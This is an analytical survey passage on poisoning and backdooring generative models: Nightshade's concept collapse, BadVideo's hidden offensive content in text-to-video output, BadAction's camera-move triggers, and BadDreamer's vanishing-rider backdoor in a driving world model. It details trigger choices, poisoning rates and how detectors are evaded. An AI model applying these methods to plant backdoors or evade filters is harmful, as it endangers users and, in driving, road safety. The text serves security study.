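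Small attacks on many concepts can together make up a large share of the update. At 100 samples each, 250 concepts take 25,000 poisoned images, a quarter of the 100,000 in the update. The exact shares are uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives the update as 50,000 images, and at that size 500 concepts would leave no room for clean ones. Ding and colleagues, most of whom also worked on Nightshade, describe the earlier set-up as 40 samples per concept in 50,000 images, which would make the share 20% for 250 concepts and 40% for 500.

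Someone who posts pictures online and waits for a scraper could not come close to any of these shares. Buying the expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced would have given an attacker control of between 0.01% and 0.1% of an image list. Poisoning a quarter of the data is plausible only if the attacker supplies a fine-tuning set, or if a developer collects data for an update from a few websites where many members poison their work. The collapse experiment is therefore better evidence of how these models fail than of what a lone attacker could do to a large one.

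### A theory of the collapse

Shan and colleagues suggested an informal explanation. A diffusion model first forms the coarse features of a picture, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and later adds the details that make it a dog. Many concepts share those coarse features, so each attack slightly damages concepts it doesn't target, and hundreds of attacks could add up to general failure.

Ding and colleagues tried to put the explanation on a mathematical footing. They modelled cross-attention, the part of the network that connects words with parts of a picture, as a problem of matching two graphs. Each point in one graph is a caption, each point in the other is a picture, and the links between points record how similar they are. Training has to find a matching between the graphs, and each captioned picture in the dataset fixes one pair of points. For a dataset of $N$ pictures $x_i$ with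 captions $y_i$, they defined the alignment difficulty as

$$AD = \frac{w}{N}\sum_{i} d_{\text{cross}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-w}{N^2}\sum_{i,k} \big|\, d_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - d_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k) \,\big|$$

Here $d_{\text{cross}}$ measures how badly a picture fits its caption, $d_{\text{img}}$ measures how much two pictures differ, and $d_{\text{txt}}$ measures how much two captions differ. All three distances come from a CLIP model. The first sum is the average mismatch between pictures and captions. The second sum grows when similar pictures have captions with very different meanings, or similar captions have very different pictures. Ding and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.8, so the first sum gets most of the weight.

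A picture of a chandelier captioned "bird" raises the first sum because the caption doesn't match the picture. It can also raise the second, because the picture resembles other pictures of chandeliers whose captions have nothing to do with birds.

If an attacker poisons one concept, the theory predicts almost no change in difficulty. The increase is at most about $w$ times the poisoning rate, or 0.008 when 1% of the data is poisoned. The false association is about as easy to learn as a true one, which would explain why the attack succeeds without affecting distant concepts.

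Ding and colleagues proved that the difficulty of learning can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, provided that the number of poisoned samples per concept stays fixed and the concepts are clearly separated initially. They conjecture that above some level of difficulty, the model collapses because it can no longer learn all the conflicting associations and instead learns a weighted average of them, which may not look like anything recognizable. Their theory doesn't specify the level of difficulty at which this happens.

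To test it, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned images, with only 40 poisoned samples per concept, and then generated pictures of 1,000 concepts, half of which had never been targeted. They counted a picture as usable if it passed thresholds for both prompt fit and visual appeal. They preferred this to FID, which they considered a poor measure of visual quality.

| Poisoned concepts | Poisoning rate | Difficulty, dirty-label | Usable pictures, dirty-label | Difficulty, clean-label | Usable pictures, clean-label |
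|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

Within each type of attack, pictures were worse when difficulty was higher, as predicted. The damage also reached concepts that weren't targeted. After dirty-label attacks on 500 concepts, 34% of pictures of untargeted concepts matched their prompts, compared with 37% for targeted ones. Pictures of "seashell" and "balloon", both at a distance of more than 4.8 from every poisoned concept, became incoherent, and their cross-attention maps turned into scattered noise. Poisoning rarer nouns instead of the 500 most common ones made little difference.

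Poisoning also reduced the share of usable pictures from other models, though by different amounts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was the most fragile, with its share falling from 89% to 18% after 100 concepts were poisoned. Many of its pictures were a single block of colour. Ding and colleagues suspect that its decoder, the part that turns the finished code back into a picture, handles unusual codes badly. A model trained from scratch on 150,000 images did better, falling from 73% to 48% after 500 concepts were poisoned.

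These results support the collapse more strongly than they support the explanation for it. In the main experiments, the number of poisoned concepts and the total share of poison rose together, so their effects can't be separated. Nearly all the measured increase in difficulty came from the first sum, which rises whenever a dataset contains more mismatched pairs. The second sum, which is meant to capture conflicts between concepts, fell slightly. The difficulty measure also doesn't work across types of attack. The clean-label attack on 500 concepts had a lower difficulty than the dirty-label attack on 100 (0.465 against 0.470) but left fewer usable pictures (47% against 58%).

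Two smaller datasets give mixed evidence on variety. On ImageNet, a collection of 1,000 kinds of picture, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pictures of 100 kinds, with some or all of the pictures mislabelled. Accuracy on the kinds they hadn't poisoned fell from 74% to 57% when half the fine-tuning pictures were mislabelled, and to 19% when all of them were. The number of false labels could easily explain that drop. But a model trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten kinds of small picture, did not collapse. With eight kinds poisoned, about a third of the training pictures had false labels, yet the model still drew the two remaining kinds correctly 87% of the time. This fits the idea that a model can tolerate many false labels if it has few associations to learn, although the models and the tests differed too.

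The distance figures from Nightshade suggest a simpler mechanism, compatible with the theory, in which damage spreads from each poisoned concept to its neighbours. On average, 18 of the 2,000 concepts lay within a distance of 6 from a poisoned one, and another 52 lay between 6 and 9. If someone poisoned 500 of the 2,000 at random, a typical untargeted concept would have four or five poisoned neighbours within a distance of 6 and another 13 between 6 and 9. Each neighbour would pull it towards a different destination. This could produce much of the averaging that Ding and colleagues describe, even for a word like "seashell" that has no poisoned near-synonym.

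### Artists and the public release

Nightshade came out on January 18, 2024, as a free program for Windows and Apple computers, according to Artnet News (2024). Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago computer scientist who led the project, told VentureBeat that people had downloaded it 250,000 times in five days, more than he had expected. His team had not tracked where the downloads came from. Glaze, a separate, earlier tool from the same group that makes an artist's style harder to copy, has reached almost seven million downloads, according to the University of Chicago Magazine.

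Shan and colleagues present the tool as a deterrent. Artists can use opt-out lists or instructions on their websites to ask companies not to scrape their work, but companies can ignore these requests, and artists have little chance of proving that a model was trained on a particular picture. Companies that respect the requests would avoid the poisoned pictures, but the others would have to find them or risk a damaged model. If that risk is expensive enough, licensing pictures from artists becomes the cheaper option.

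The spread to related concepts strengthens the case for poisoning as a deterrent, because a few artists who poison "fantasy art" also make the model less useful for dragons and castles. But poisoning gives a single artist little direct protection, since a scraper can still collect the picture. The deterrent works only if enough people poison the same concepts, preferably with the same substitute concepts. Poisoning also doesn't affect clean copies that companies collected before 2024.

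For poisoned pictures to make up a quarter of a collection of 600 million images, each of the 250,000 early downloaders would have to post about 600 of them, and scrapers would have to collect every one. Reaching the 8% that already did serious damage in Ding and colleagues' test would still require about 190 each. Corrupting a single concept is far more realistic. By the earlier rough estimate, that would require 4,800 poisoned pictures in such a collection, or one each from about 2% of the downloaders. However, download counts do not show how many pictures people have actually altered and posted.

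One objection is that people with worse motives could use the same method. Zhao acknowledged this risk in an interview reproduced in AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, but said attackers would need thousands of poisoned samples to do real damage to larger models. The tool also can't target only companies that ignore opt-outs, so a university group that trains on the same public dataset would get the poisoned samples too.

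A more practical objection is that companies can clean the pictures. LightShed, a tool presented in 2025, detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy in tests and removed them, according to the University of Cambridge. Its developers say in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that protection like Nightshade gives artists a false sense of security. If cleaning is cheap, the deterrent is weaker, because a company could keep scraping without paying anyone.

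There appears to be no documented case of Nightshade damaging a deployed image generator. A commentary from the Actuaries Institute in Australia describes the method as untested in the real world and notes that ruining an entire model would take an enormous number of poisoned pictures. The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that the tool has had no effect. Companies rarely explain why they drop a dataset or delay an update. A company that found the damage in testing could also return to the last clean version of its model, as Ding and colleagues recommend, before any user saw the faulty one.

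## Backdoors in video generators

Researchers first planted backdoors in image diffusion models, and the earliest triggers were patterns in the random noise these models start from. With TrojDiff and BadDiffusion (both 2023), an attacker who added the right pattern to that noise got a chosen picture back. Few people who use an image generator touch the noise, so later attacks moved the trigger into the prompt. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2023), tampered only with the text encoder. Some of their triggers were letters that look like ordinary ones. In one example from *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), a single look-alike "o" makes the model draw ducks in a river. Also in 2023, Zhai, Dong and colleagues showed that poisoned pairs of captions and images could plant a backdoor. According to *Gungnir*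 (2025), theirs was the first attack on latent diffusion models, which work on compressed codes, as most current generators do. It could make the model produce a patch of pixels, a chosen object or a chosen visual style. Backdoors have since become faster to plant and harder to see. *TooBad* (2026) uses a noise pattern that already pushes an untouched model slightly towards the attacker's picture, which cuts the planting time about tenfold. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes a clean-label backdoor, by its own account the first for text-to-image models.

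### What a prompt leaves open

In most of these attacks, the trigger replaces what the user asked for with a fixed picture or one kind of object. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can detect the mismatch by comparing pictures with prompts. Their paper presents BadVideo, which they believe is the first backdoor attack on text-to-video generators. *Parasite* (2025) similarly argues that defences work against the older attacks because those attacks usually have fixed, easily defined targets.

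An attacker can avoid a mismatch with the prompt by changing only what the prompt doesn't mention. A prompt leaves far more unspecified in a video than in a still image. For example, "A woman is sitting and talking to the camera" specifies who is in the clip and what she does. The generator has to fill in the room, the furniture and the pictures on the wall, as well as how each of them changes from frame to frame. Users rarely specify how a background should change, so almost any change is compatible with the prompt.

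A video generator fills in details missing from the caption with what it learned from its training clips. Image generators do this readily, as Jang and colleagues showed with a toy that appeared in every picture although no caption mentioned it. A backdoor makes such a detail depend on a trigger in the caption. If the training clips show a changing billboard whenever their captions contain a certain word, and never otherwise, the network lowers its loss by generating a changing billboard when it receives that word and at no other time.

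An attacker can also spread harmful content across several frames of a video. Software that checks generated videos for such content usually examines each frame separately, so it can miss content that is recognizable only when the frames are viewed in sequence.

### Three ways to change a clip

BadVideo exploits these gaps in three ways. In one, it splits an offensive word in two and shows the halves in different frames. No single frame contains the word, but someone watching the whole clip can read it.

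An attacker can also make an object that the prompt didn't mention turn into something else. In one example, a man loads boxes of strawberries into a car, as the user requested, while political content on a billboard behind him gradually becomes an insult.

The last approach changes the visual style of the whole scene. For example, an ordinary setting slowly takes on the atmosphere of a horror film, or a peaceful political scene decays into ruins. The subject and the action stay the same, and the prompt contains no description of mood.

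To make a poisoned clip, Wang and colleagues started with an ordinary caption. A language model wrote descriptions of a first and a last frame, which kept the captioned scene but showed the extra element at different stages. An image generator drew the two frames, and a video generator generated the motion between them. The researchers then paired the clip with the original caption plus the trigger.

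These samples fall between dirty-label and clean-label. The caption correctly describes the main scene, so comparing it with the clip reveals little, but anyone who watches to the end can see the offensive part. The poisoned clips are also entirely synthetic, whereas the clean clips come from a collection of existing videos. A filter for generated footage might therefore separate them, at least until developers routinely fine-tune on generated clips.

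Wang and colleagues put the cost of 200 poisoned clips at $6.33 in rented computing time. That figure excludes fine-tuning, which probably costs more, but in their scenario the customer already pays the attacker for it.

### Results on four generators

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two open generators, LaVie and Open-Sora 1.2, each on 1,000 captioned clips from a high-quality part of Panda-70M, 200 of them poisoned. The attacker is the third party that a customer has hired to do the fine-tuning. The text encoder stayed unchanged, so the backdoor lies entirely in the part of the model that produces the video.

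They then inserted the trigger at random positions in 1,000 captions not used for training. A multimodal language model used all the frames of each resulting video to judge whether it contained the attacker's content, and volunteers judged 100 of the videos. In a supplement, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more generators, CogVideoX-5b and Wan2.1.

The table gives the range across the three strategies. Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is the video counterpart of FID, and lower is better. It is measured here on prompts without the trigger. "Scene kept" is the share of videos in which a judge model still detected the prompt's main subject and action.

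| Generator | FVD, original model | FVD, clean fine-tuning | FVD, backdoored | Scene kept, clean fine-tuning | Scene kept, backdoored | Success, model judge | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVie | 394 | 327 | 320–353 | 78.5% | 72.8–76.4% | 84.3–88.2% | 90.2–92.3% |
| Open-Sora 1.2 | 342 | 311 | 312–358 | 89.6% | 71.0–74.9% | 80.5–96.4% | 79.5–93.5% |
| CogVideoX-5b | 426 | 420 | 432–444 | 78.2% | 75.4–77.1% | 86.1–88.5% | 93.2–95.6% |
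| Wan2.1 | 467 | 458 | 445–459 | 84.2% | 81.8–84.1% | 88.9–90.1% | 92.2–94.0% |

The success rates are high for all four models, and the judges never found the attacker's content in videos from models without a backdoor, so they were not simply answering yes every time. But they knew what to look for. Wang and colleagues asked the model judge only whether both halves of the split word appeared somewhere in the clip, and, for the change of style, whether the atmosphere was turning to horror by the end. The volunteers also had to decide whether a clip contained a given target. The experiments therefore show that the content is present. But the attack has little point if viewers miss it, and the experiments didn't measure how many unsuspecting viewers would put the two halves together or notice a billboard in the background.

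The loss of requested content varied widely between models. The share of videos that kept the requested scene fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on LaVie and by less than 3 on CogVideoX-5b and Wan2.1. On Open-Sora it fell by 15 to 19 points, from nearly nine in ten videos to fewer than three in four. Wang and colleagues call the preservation robust because it stays above 70% on every model. That seems too generous for Open-Sora, since a user who typed the trigger by accident would fairly often get a video of the wrong thing. It isn't clear why Open-Sora lost so much more than the others.

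Clean quality matters because the customer checks nothing else. He can compare the returned model only with the original he handed over, since he has no cleanly fine-tuned copy. On LaVie and Wan2.1, every backdoored version scored better than the original, so he would see an improvement and suspect nothing. All three backdoored versions of CogVideoX-5b and two of the three for Open-Sora scored slightly worse than the original. The gap was at most 5%, which a customer could easily attribute to the new training clips. Scores for how well videos matched their prompts barely changed on any of the four models.

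The backdoor also survived further training on clean clips, and it got past several content filters.

### How much poison it takes

Wang and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 30% on LaVie. With 20% of the clips poisoned, all three strategies exceeded 80% success, as scored by the model judge. Quality on clean prompts stayed about the same at every rate, so a careful attacker has little reason to choose a lower one. Three backdoors, each with its own trigger, also remained effective when combined in one model.

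These tests can't show whether the attacker needs 200 clips or a fifth of the data. The fine-tuning set always contained 1,000 clips, so the number and share of poisoned clips rose together. Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest that the number matters more when the trigger is rare. If that carries over to video, 200 poisoned clips might still work in a fine-tuning set of 100,000.

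The attack may work less well on a generator trained on millions of clips, because the model sees each clip far less often. Wang and colleagues trained for 200 passes over their clips, so their model saw each poisoned clip 200 times. The success rate rose with the number of passes and had reached 70% for every strategy after 80 passes. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can train for longer, but one who only uploads clips to a video platform can't control how many passes the model makes.

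### Who sets it off

The choice of trigger affects who is at risk. On LaVie, Wang and colleagues tested two triggers that stand out less than a rare word: a Cyrillic letter in place of its Latin lookalike, and the ordinary-looking phrase "camera pans slowly". The volunteers judged both to succeed 89% to 93% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-4o look for triggers in prompts, it caught 25.1% of the rare words, 3.1% of the Cyrillic letters and 1.0% of the phrases.

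In BadVideo's scenario, the attacker activates the backdoor by submitting a prompt that contains the trigger. This achieves little by itself, because only the attacker sees the offensive clip. He could publish the clip to embarrass the company that runs the generator, or he could get the trigger into other people's prompts. For example, he could put a look-alike letter in a prompt that people copy from a website, and readers would not notice it.

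A trigger that is a common phrase needs no such help, because ordinary users will eventually type it. The backdoor then begins to resemble prompt-specific poisoning and has the same drawback for the attacker, since users would soon complain. The attacker has to choose between a trigger that reaches many people and one that stays hidden for a long time.

A trigger phrase might also let attackers who don't control the training plant a backdoor. A captioning model is unlikely to add a nonsense word to its description of a clip, but it might well write "camera pans slowly" about a clip with a slow pan. An uploader could hide the content only in clips of that kind and rely on the captioning model to supply the trigger. Each clean clip with a slow pan would weaken the poison's effect, as clean pictures of dogs do with Nightshade. BadVideo's experiments don't show whether the attack would still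 work, because their attacker writes the captions himself.

### A stream of controls

Triggers can be placed in images as well as in words. In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) poisoned ControlNets, add-ons that let a user guide an image generator with a picture of edges, depths or a pose. When the guiding picture contained a subtle mark, the generator produced explicit images, even though the prompt contained no trigger.

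Interactive video generators take a stream of such guidance. The user supplies a starting picture, optionally a prompt, and then a series of actions such as camera movements, and the model extends the video as the actions come in. This makes these generators world models too. In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the first backdoor that uses the stream of actions as its trigger. The only earlier attacks on video generators they name are BadVideo and one on a driving model.

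One backdoor attack targeted Astra, an interactive world model built on Wan2.1. Astra generates a video in chunks, and each new chunk depends on the prompt, all previous chunks and all actions up to that point. The model needs the history of actions to keep track of where the camera is, so it can also learn to recognize a pattern in that history.

The trigger is a fixed series of four short camera moves. Wu and colleagues took ordinary clips with recorded camera positions and replaced part of each record with this series. They left the frames before the series unchanged and froze the picture from there on. They also kept the later camera moves in the record, so in each sample the camera keeps moving but the picture doesn't change. A model trained on enough of these samples behaves normally until the four moves occur, then repeats the same picture whatever the user does.

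The attacker in this case adapts the model himself and uploads it to a public platform, where others download it. He controls the training loss as well as the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{poisoned}}$$

The two terms are the usual training loss on clean and poisoned samples. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3, so an error on a poisoned clip counts three times as much as the same error on a clean one. With 37.5% of the samples poisoned, and if the weight applies sample by sample, poisoned samples carry about 64% of the total weight. An attacker who could supply data but not change the loss might get a similar effect by including every poisoned clip three times, though duplicates are easy to find.

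### What the frozen model shows

Wu and colleagues used only 100 clips for training and another 100 for testing. They counted a video as frozen if its frames after the trigger differed from one another, on average, no more than the frames of the stillest of 100 ordinary videos. This is a loose test, since even the stillest ordinary video moves a little. But ten volunteers who watched the triggered videos judged 89.6% of them frozen, close to the test's 91.0%. For comparison, the researchers also tried triggers in the prompt and in the starting picture, and combinations that take effect only when all the parts are present.

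| Trigger | Frozen, by frame similarity | Frozen, by volunteers | FVD without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | – | 345.7 |
| Camera moves | 91.0% | 89.6% | 759.1 |
| Word in the prompt | 29.7% | 26.9% | 758.1 |
| Pattern in the starting picture (most successful of five) | 69.4% | 61.3% | 2,125.2 |
| Word and camera moves | 84.7% | 81.2% | 772.4 |
| Picture and camera moves | 82.1% | 83.4% | 1,968.5 |
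| Picture and word | 58.5% | 52.3% | 2,117.8 |
| All three | 80.4% | 73.2% | 2,050.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the stream of actions is the most vulnerable input of those they tested. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because they tuned the trigger length, the share of poison, the weight $\lambda$ and the amount of training to suit their own attack, while they took the rival triggers from older work on classifiers. A word in a prompt can also plant a strong backdoor in this family of models. BadVideo reached about 90% on Wan2.1, on which Astra is built, with ten times as many clips and many more passes through them. The 29.7% for the text trigger here probably reflects the small training set more than any natural resistance of the text input.

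The experiment shows that four ordinary camera moves are enough to trigger the backdoor. A filter that checks prompts or pictures can't detect the trigger, because it is in neither.

The damage to clean output is a bigger problem for the attacker. When no trigger was present, the backdoored model's FVD was more than twice the clean model's. Wu and colleagues regard this as acceptable because the other backdoors did no better. But a user would compare the download with the original Astra, not with other backdoored models, and a gap that large could well make them suspicious. The backdoor itself may not have caused the gap. A word trigger and a trigger made of camera moves produced almost the same score, which suggests a shared cause, such as fine-tuning on only 100 clips. Wu and colleagues describe the clean model only as "benign", so it is unclear whether it went through the same fine-tuning.

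The paper also describes the combined triggers as stealthier, because several conditions must coincide to activate the backdoor. This does make it harder to discover by accident. But every combination that included a pattern in the picture pushed the FVD to around 2,000, so the model's output would be visibly poor in everyday use. Only the combination of a word with camera moves avoided this.

The single trigger could go off by accident, because it is a series of four ordinary moves, and people who explore a generated world go forwards and turn all the time. Accidents would be rare if the model reacts only to moves of exactly the right size, but if it has learned something looser, users would run into frozen worlds fairly soon. Wu and colleagues found that four moves made a better trigger than two, three or five, but they do not give success rates for near misses, which would be the most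 useful figures for a defender.

A frozen picture is also among the easiest things to teach such a model, because the network already receives the earlier chunks and only has to copy the last one. About 38 poisoned clips were enough for this, but a more elaborate false future might need more.

Two existing detectors, both designed for image generators, did poorly. Wu and colleagues set them to aim for a false-alarm rate of 5% on clean samples. T2IShield caught half of the samples triggered by camera moves, compared with at least 86% of those triggered by a word or a picture pattern, and UFID caught 18% of the camera-move samples. For the combined triggers, detection rates were between 10% and 39%. The precision reported for some of the combinations implies a false-alarm rate far above 5%, so these numbers deserve some caution. The general result is still unsurprising, because neither detector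 checks the actions.

### Appearance or prediction

BadVideo changes what appears in a clip and how it develops, but it doesn't necessarily change the model's grasp of motion. A billboard that turns into an insult breaks the rules of the real world, but the model can learn to draw it without also learning that cars pass through one another or that dropped cups rise. Wang and colleagues measured visual quality, agreement with the prompt and the presence of the attacker's content. These measurements wouldn't show whether a triggered model still predicts ordinary movement correctly. Most triggered videos kept the action the user asked for, which is mild evidence that it does. Answering the question properly would require testing the physical plausibility of triggered clips while ignoring the altered background.

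BadAction comes closer to attacking the learned dynamics, because it cuts the connection between an action and the state that follows. A person at the controls would notice at once that the picture had stopped, but a planner might not. If all its candidate actions came after the trigger, braking and accelerating would lead to the same predicted future, and the planner would have no basis for choosing between them. A planner that tries thousands of action sequences could even hit on the four-move trigger by chance, with no attacker present. These effects on planners are conjecture, since Wu and colleagues tested the video and not a planner that relies on it.

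A frozen world is recognizably wrong, so an attacker who wants a car to do something dangerous would do better with a false prediction that looks normal. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) tried to make a driving model produce such predictions. The model learned to predict a clear road whenever a certain kind of rider was coming towards the car.

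## How altered clips change the motion a video model predicts

BadDreamer changes what a model has learned about how one frame leads to the next. The basic effect is easier to see with a falling ball, because physics gives the ball's exact motion.

In an invented example, a developer trains a video model on clips of falling balls, and an attacker has altered 5% of the clips so that the balls accelerate at 4.9 m/s², half of normal gravity. The motion the model predicts depends on how it handles contradictory examples.

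### Balls that fall too slowly

Some models output a single next state and train on the squared error between that state and the true one. Under squared error, the best single answer is the average. With a share $p$ of false clips, such a model learns

$$g_{\text{model}} = (1-p)\,g_{\text{true}} + p\,g_{\text{false}} = 0.95 \times 9.8 + 0.05 \times 4.9 \approx 9.56\ \text{m/s}^2$$

After one second, a real ball has fallen 4.90 m and the model's predicted ball 4.78 m, an error of about 12 cm. No training clip shows a ball falling at the predicted rate. The error occurs in every prediction, so anyone who can measure a fall accurately enough can find it in a single predicted clip.

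A diffusion model is also trained with a squared-error loss, but it usually behaves differently. Although the loss makes each prediction of the noise an average, the network makes many predictions in a row. At first the clip is almost pure noise, and both kinds of fall are possible. Once the ball's path begins to emerge, one kind fits better, and the later steps sharpen it. Ideally, the finished clips match the proportions in the training data, so about one in twenty shows the slow fall. The ball is 2.45 m too high after a second in that clip and in the right place in the other nineteen. A tester who generates 20 clips has a 64% chance of seeing at least one slow fall, and needs 59 clips for a 95% chance.

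Real generators don't reproduce proportions this well. In *PISA Experiments*, Li, Michel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open generator Open-Sora on simulated clips of falling objects. A single picture doesn't show how far away an object is, so the same starting picture allows a range of fall times. The researchers could calculate how often each time should occur. They generated 128 clips from each of 50 pictures, and for all 50, the fall times differed from the correct distribution in a statistical test. In the invented example, a real generator might therefore show the slow fall in noticeably more or less than a twentieth of the clips, though the test doesn't measure the size of the mismatch.

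The attacker can also give the false clips something visible in common. Suppose all the slow balls are red and no honest clip contains a red ball. A model flexible enough to connect colour with motion can then lower its loss by making red balls fall slowly and all others normally, even though the false clips still make up only 5% of the data. This is a backdoor with the red ball as its trigger, and a tester who never drops a red ball won't find it. If 500 honest clips also showed red balls, matching the attacker's 500, a model that samples would get about half of the red balls wrong.

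An early experiment suggests that video models can connect motion with appearance. *Visual Dynamics* (2018) describes a network trained on clips of simple shapes, in which circles moved down when triangles moved up, while squares and circles moved independently. The network learned each shape's range of motions, in roughly the right proportions, and the link between circles and triangles.

### How errors grow over a rollout

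A small error in the learned dynamics can grow large when a planner chains predictions. In the averaged case, the ball is only about 0.2 mm too high after the first frame at 24 frames a second. But the model also gets the ball's speed slightly wrong and uses that speed in its next prediction, so the gap grows with the square of the time. It reaches 12 cm after 24 frames and 49 cm after 48. A test that compares only the predicted next frame with the true one would probably miss the problem.

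Errors grow faster in some situations than in others. Suppose each prediction adds a new error $\delta$ and multiplies the existing error by a factor $L$. After $n$ steps, starting from the correct state, the error is

$$e_n = \delta\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1)$$

A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom wherever it starts, so old errors shrink and $L$ is below 1. At $L = 0.9$, the error levels off at about ten times $\delta$. When a pencil is balanced on its tip, the slightest tilt grows, so $L$ is above 1. At $L = 1.1$, the error after fifty steps is more than 1,100 times $\delta$. If old errors neither grow nor shrink, $L$ is 1 and the error after fifty steps is 50 times $\delta$.

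Another risk with models that sample is that a false event can be rare in single predictions but common in long rollouts. For example, if an object has a 5% chance of vanishing at each step and never returns, there is a 64% chance that it will be gone after 20 steps.

### Laws of motion or similar cases

If altered clips taught a video model a false value for gravity, the error would affect every falling object if the model had learned gravity as a law, but only scenes similar to those clips if it imitates the most similar training clip. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) investigated which description fits video models better.

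The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated clips of plain shapes, so they knew the exact laws of motion and everything the models had seen. In the simplest clips, a ball moved sideways at constant speed. The models received the first three frames and predicted the rest. For new balls within the trained range of speeds and sizes, a model with 310 million parameters and three million training clips had an average speed error of 0.012. Most of that error came from measuring speeds from pixels, which gave an error of 0.010 even on the true clips. Outside the trained range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error there. A smaller model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

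Kang and colleagues also trained models on clips of only slow balls (speeds from 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When such a model was given a ball moving at a speed in between, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until its motion resembled the training clips. When the gap in the training speeds was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right.

Physically accurate clips can also cause a model to predict the wrong motion. Researchers trained one model on clips of fast balls moving right, and another on the same clips plus their mirror images, in which the balls moved left. They then gave both models slow balls moving right, which neither training set included. The second model sometimes made the ball reverse direction for no physical reason, possibly because a mirrored clip was the closest match in its training data.

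When different features of a scene matched different training clips, colour had the most influence on the model's prediction, followed by size, speed and then shape. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls as soon as the given frames ended.

Kang and colleagues didn't study poisoning, so any conclusions about attacks are inferences. If a model relies on similar cases, an attacker needs false clips only of scenes like the target, and clean clips of other scenes offer little protection. Colour would make a good trigger. The mirrored clips all obeyed the laws of motion, which suggests a subtler attack. An attacker might be able to cause impossible motion in a chosen situation by adding only physically correct clips, which a filter for impossible motion wouldn't catch.

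But the models did more than copy. When Kang and colleagues increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60, in more complicated scenes with several kinds of objects, the share of implausible clips for new combinations fell from 67% to 10%. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar mixture of copying and generalizing for still images. Diffusion models extrapolated only slightly beyond the sizes they had trained on, but at all but one of the sizes outside that range, their output was closer to the right answer than the nearest training example was.

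### A hundred clips of falling balls

Attempts to improve generators give the best available idea of how much data it takes to change the gravity a large model predicts. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave six video generators a picture of a ball in mid-air and measured its fall. The average acceleration ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 m/s², less than a quarter of Earth's gravity. Slow motion alone doesn't explain this. Generated clips have no fixed time scale, but adjusting the playback speed didn't make the falls consistent. When two balls started falling at the same time from different heights, they often took different times to cover the same distance, which no change of speed could correct.

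The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, Wan 5B, on 100 simulated clips of a single falling ball. They trained a small add-on, with about 1% as many parameters as the model, for six hours on two processors. The average acceleration rose from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², though individual falls still ranged from 1.24 to 16.64. Motion also improved in scenes that weren't in the 100 clips. Two balls dropped together fell at more nearly equal rates, and blocks slid down ramps more realistically. The model therefore seems more likely to have learned something general about falling than to have copied the nearest clip.

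Li and colleagues needed about 5,000 clips to get their best results with Open-Sora. Their model also generalised less well, and its timing error roughly doubled when objects fell from heights or distances outside the range it was trained on.

A hundred clips with the wrong gravity could presumably make a model's predictions less accurate just as easily, but neither group tested this. Their models were also easy to change because every fine-tuning clip showed the same gravity. An attacker who supplies 5% of the clips has to counteract the effect of the other 95%.

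Existing errors can make an attack harder to detect. A shift from 9.8 to 9.56 m/s² would be very hard to notice in a generator whose balls already fall at 1.81 m/s². *Principia* (2026) shows that recent generators still get simple falls and collisions wrong, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that building physics into training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Thozhiyoor and colleagues suspect that slow-motion footage in the training data is one cause of the slow falls. They didn't test this, but if they are right, ordinary web video already has the kind of effect that the hypothetical attack is meant to produce.

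### A rider who vanishes

BadDreamer trains a video model to predict that one kind of oncoming rider will disappear, a much narrower false rule than a change in gravity. Shuai and colleagues believe theirs is the first study of training-time backdoors in video world models for driving. They attacked two open models. VaViM predicts what the car's front camera will see, and VaVAM uses VaViM's internal description of the scene to plan the car's path.

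Each training record is a window of eight frames from the nuScenes dataset. VaViM receives the first four as context and learns to predict the last four. To poison a window, the researchers edited the context frames to show a delivery rider in a yellow helmet coming towards the car. They matched the rider's size, position and lighting to the scene. They left the last four frames unchanged, so the rider approaches for four frames and is gone in the fifth.

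VaViM is not a diffusion model. It turns a window into a sequence of tokens, codes that stand for small pieces of the frames, and predicts them one at a time. Shuai and colleagues fine-tuned it with the usual loss for such models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{window}} = -\sum_{k=m+1}^{n} \log P_\theta\big(w_k \mid w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}\big)$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_m$ are the tokens of the four context frames in one window, and $w_{m+1}$ to $w_n$ are those of the four future frames. Training lowers the average loss over clean and poisoned windows together. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the window's future frames, which in a poisoned window show the road without the rider.

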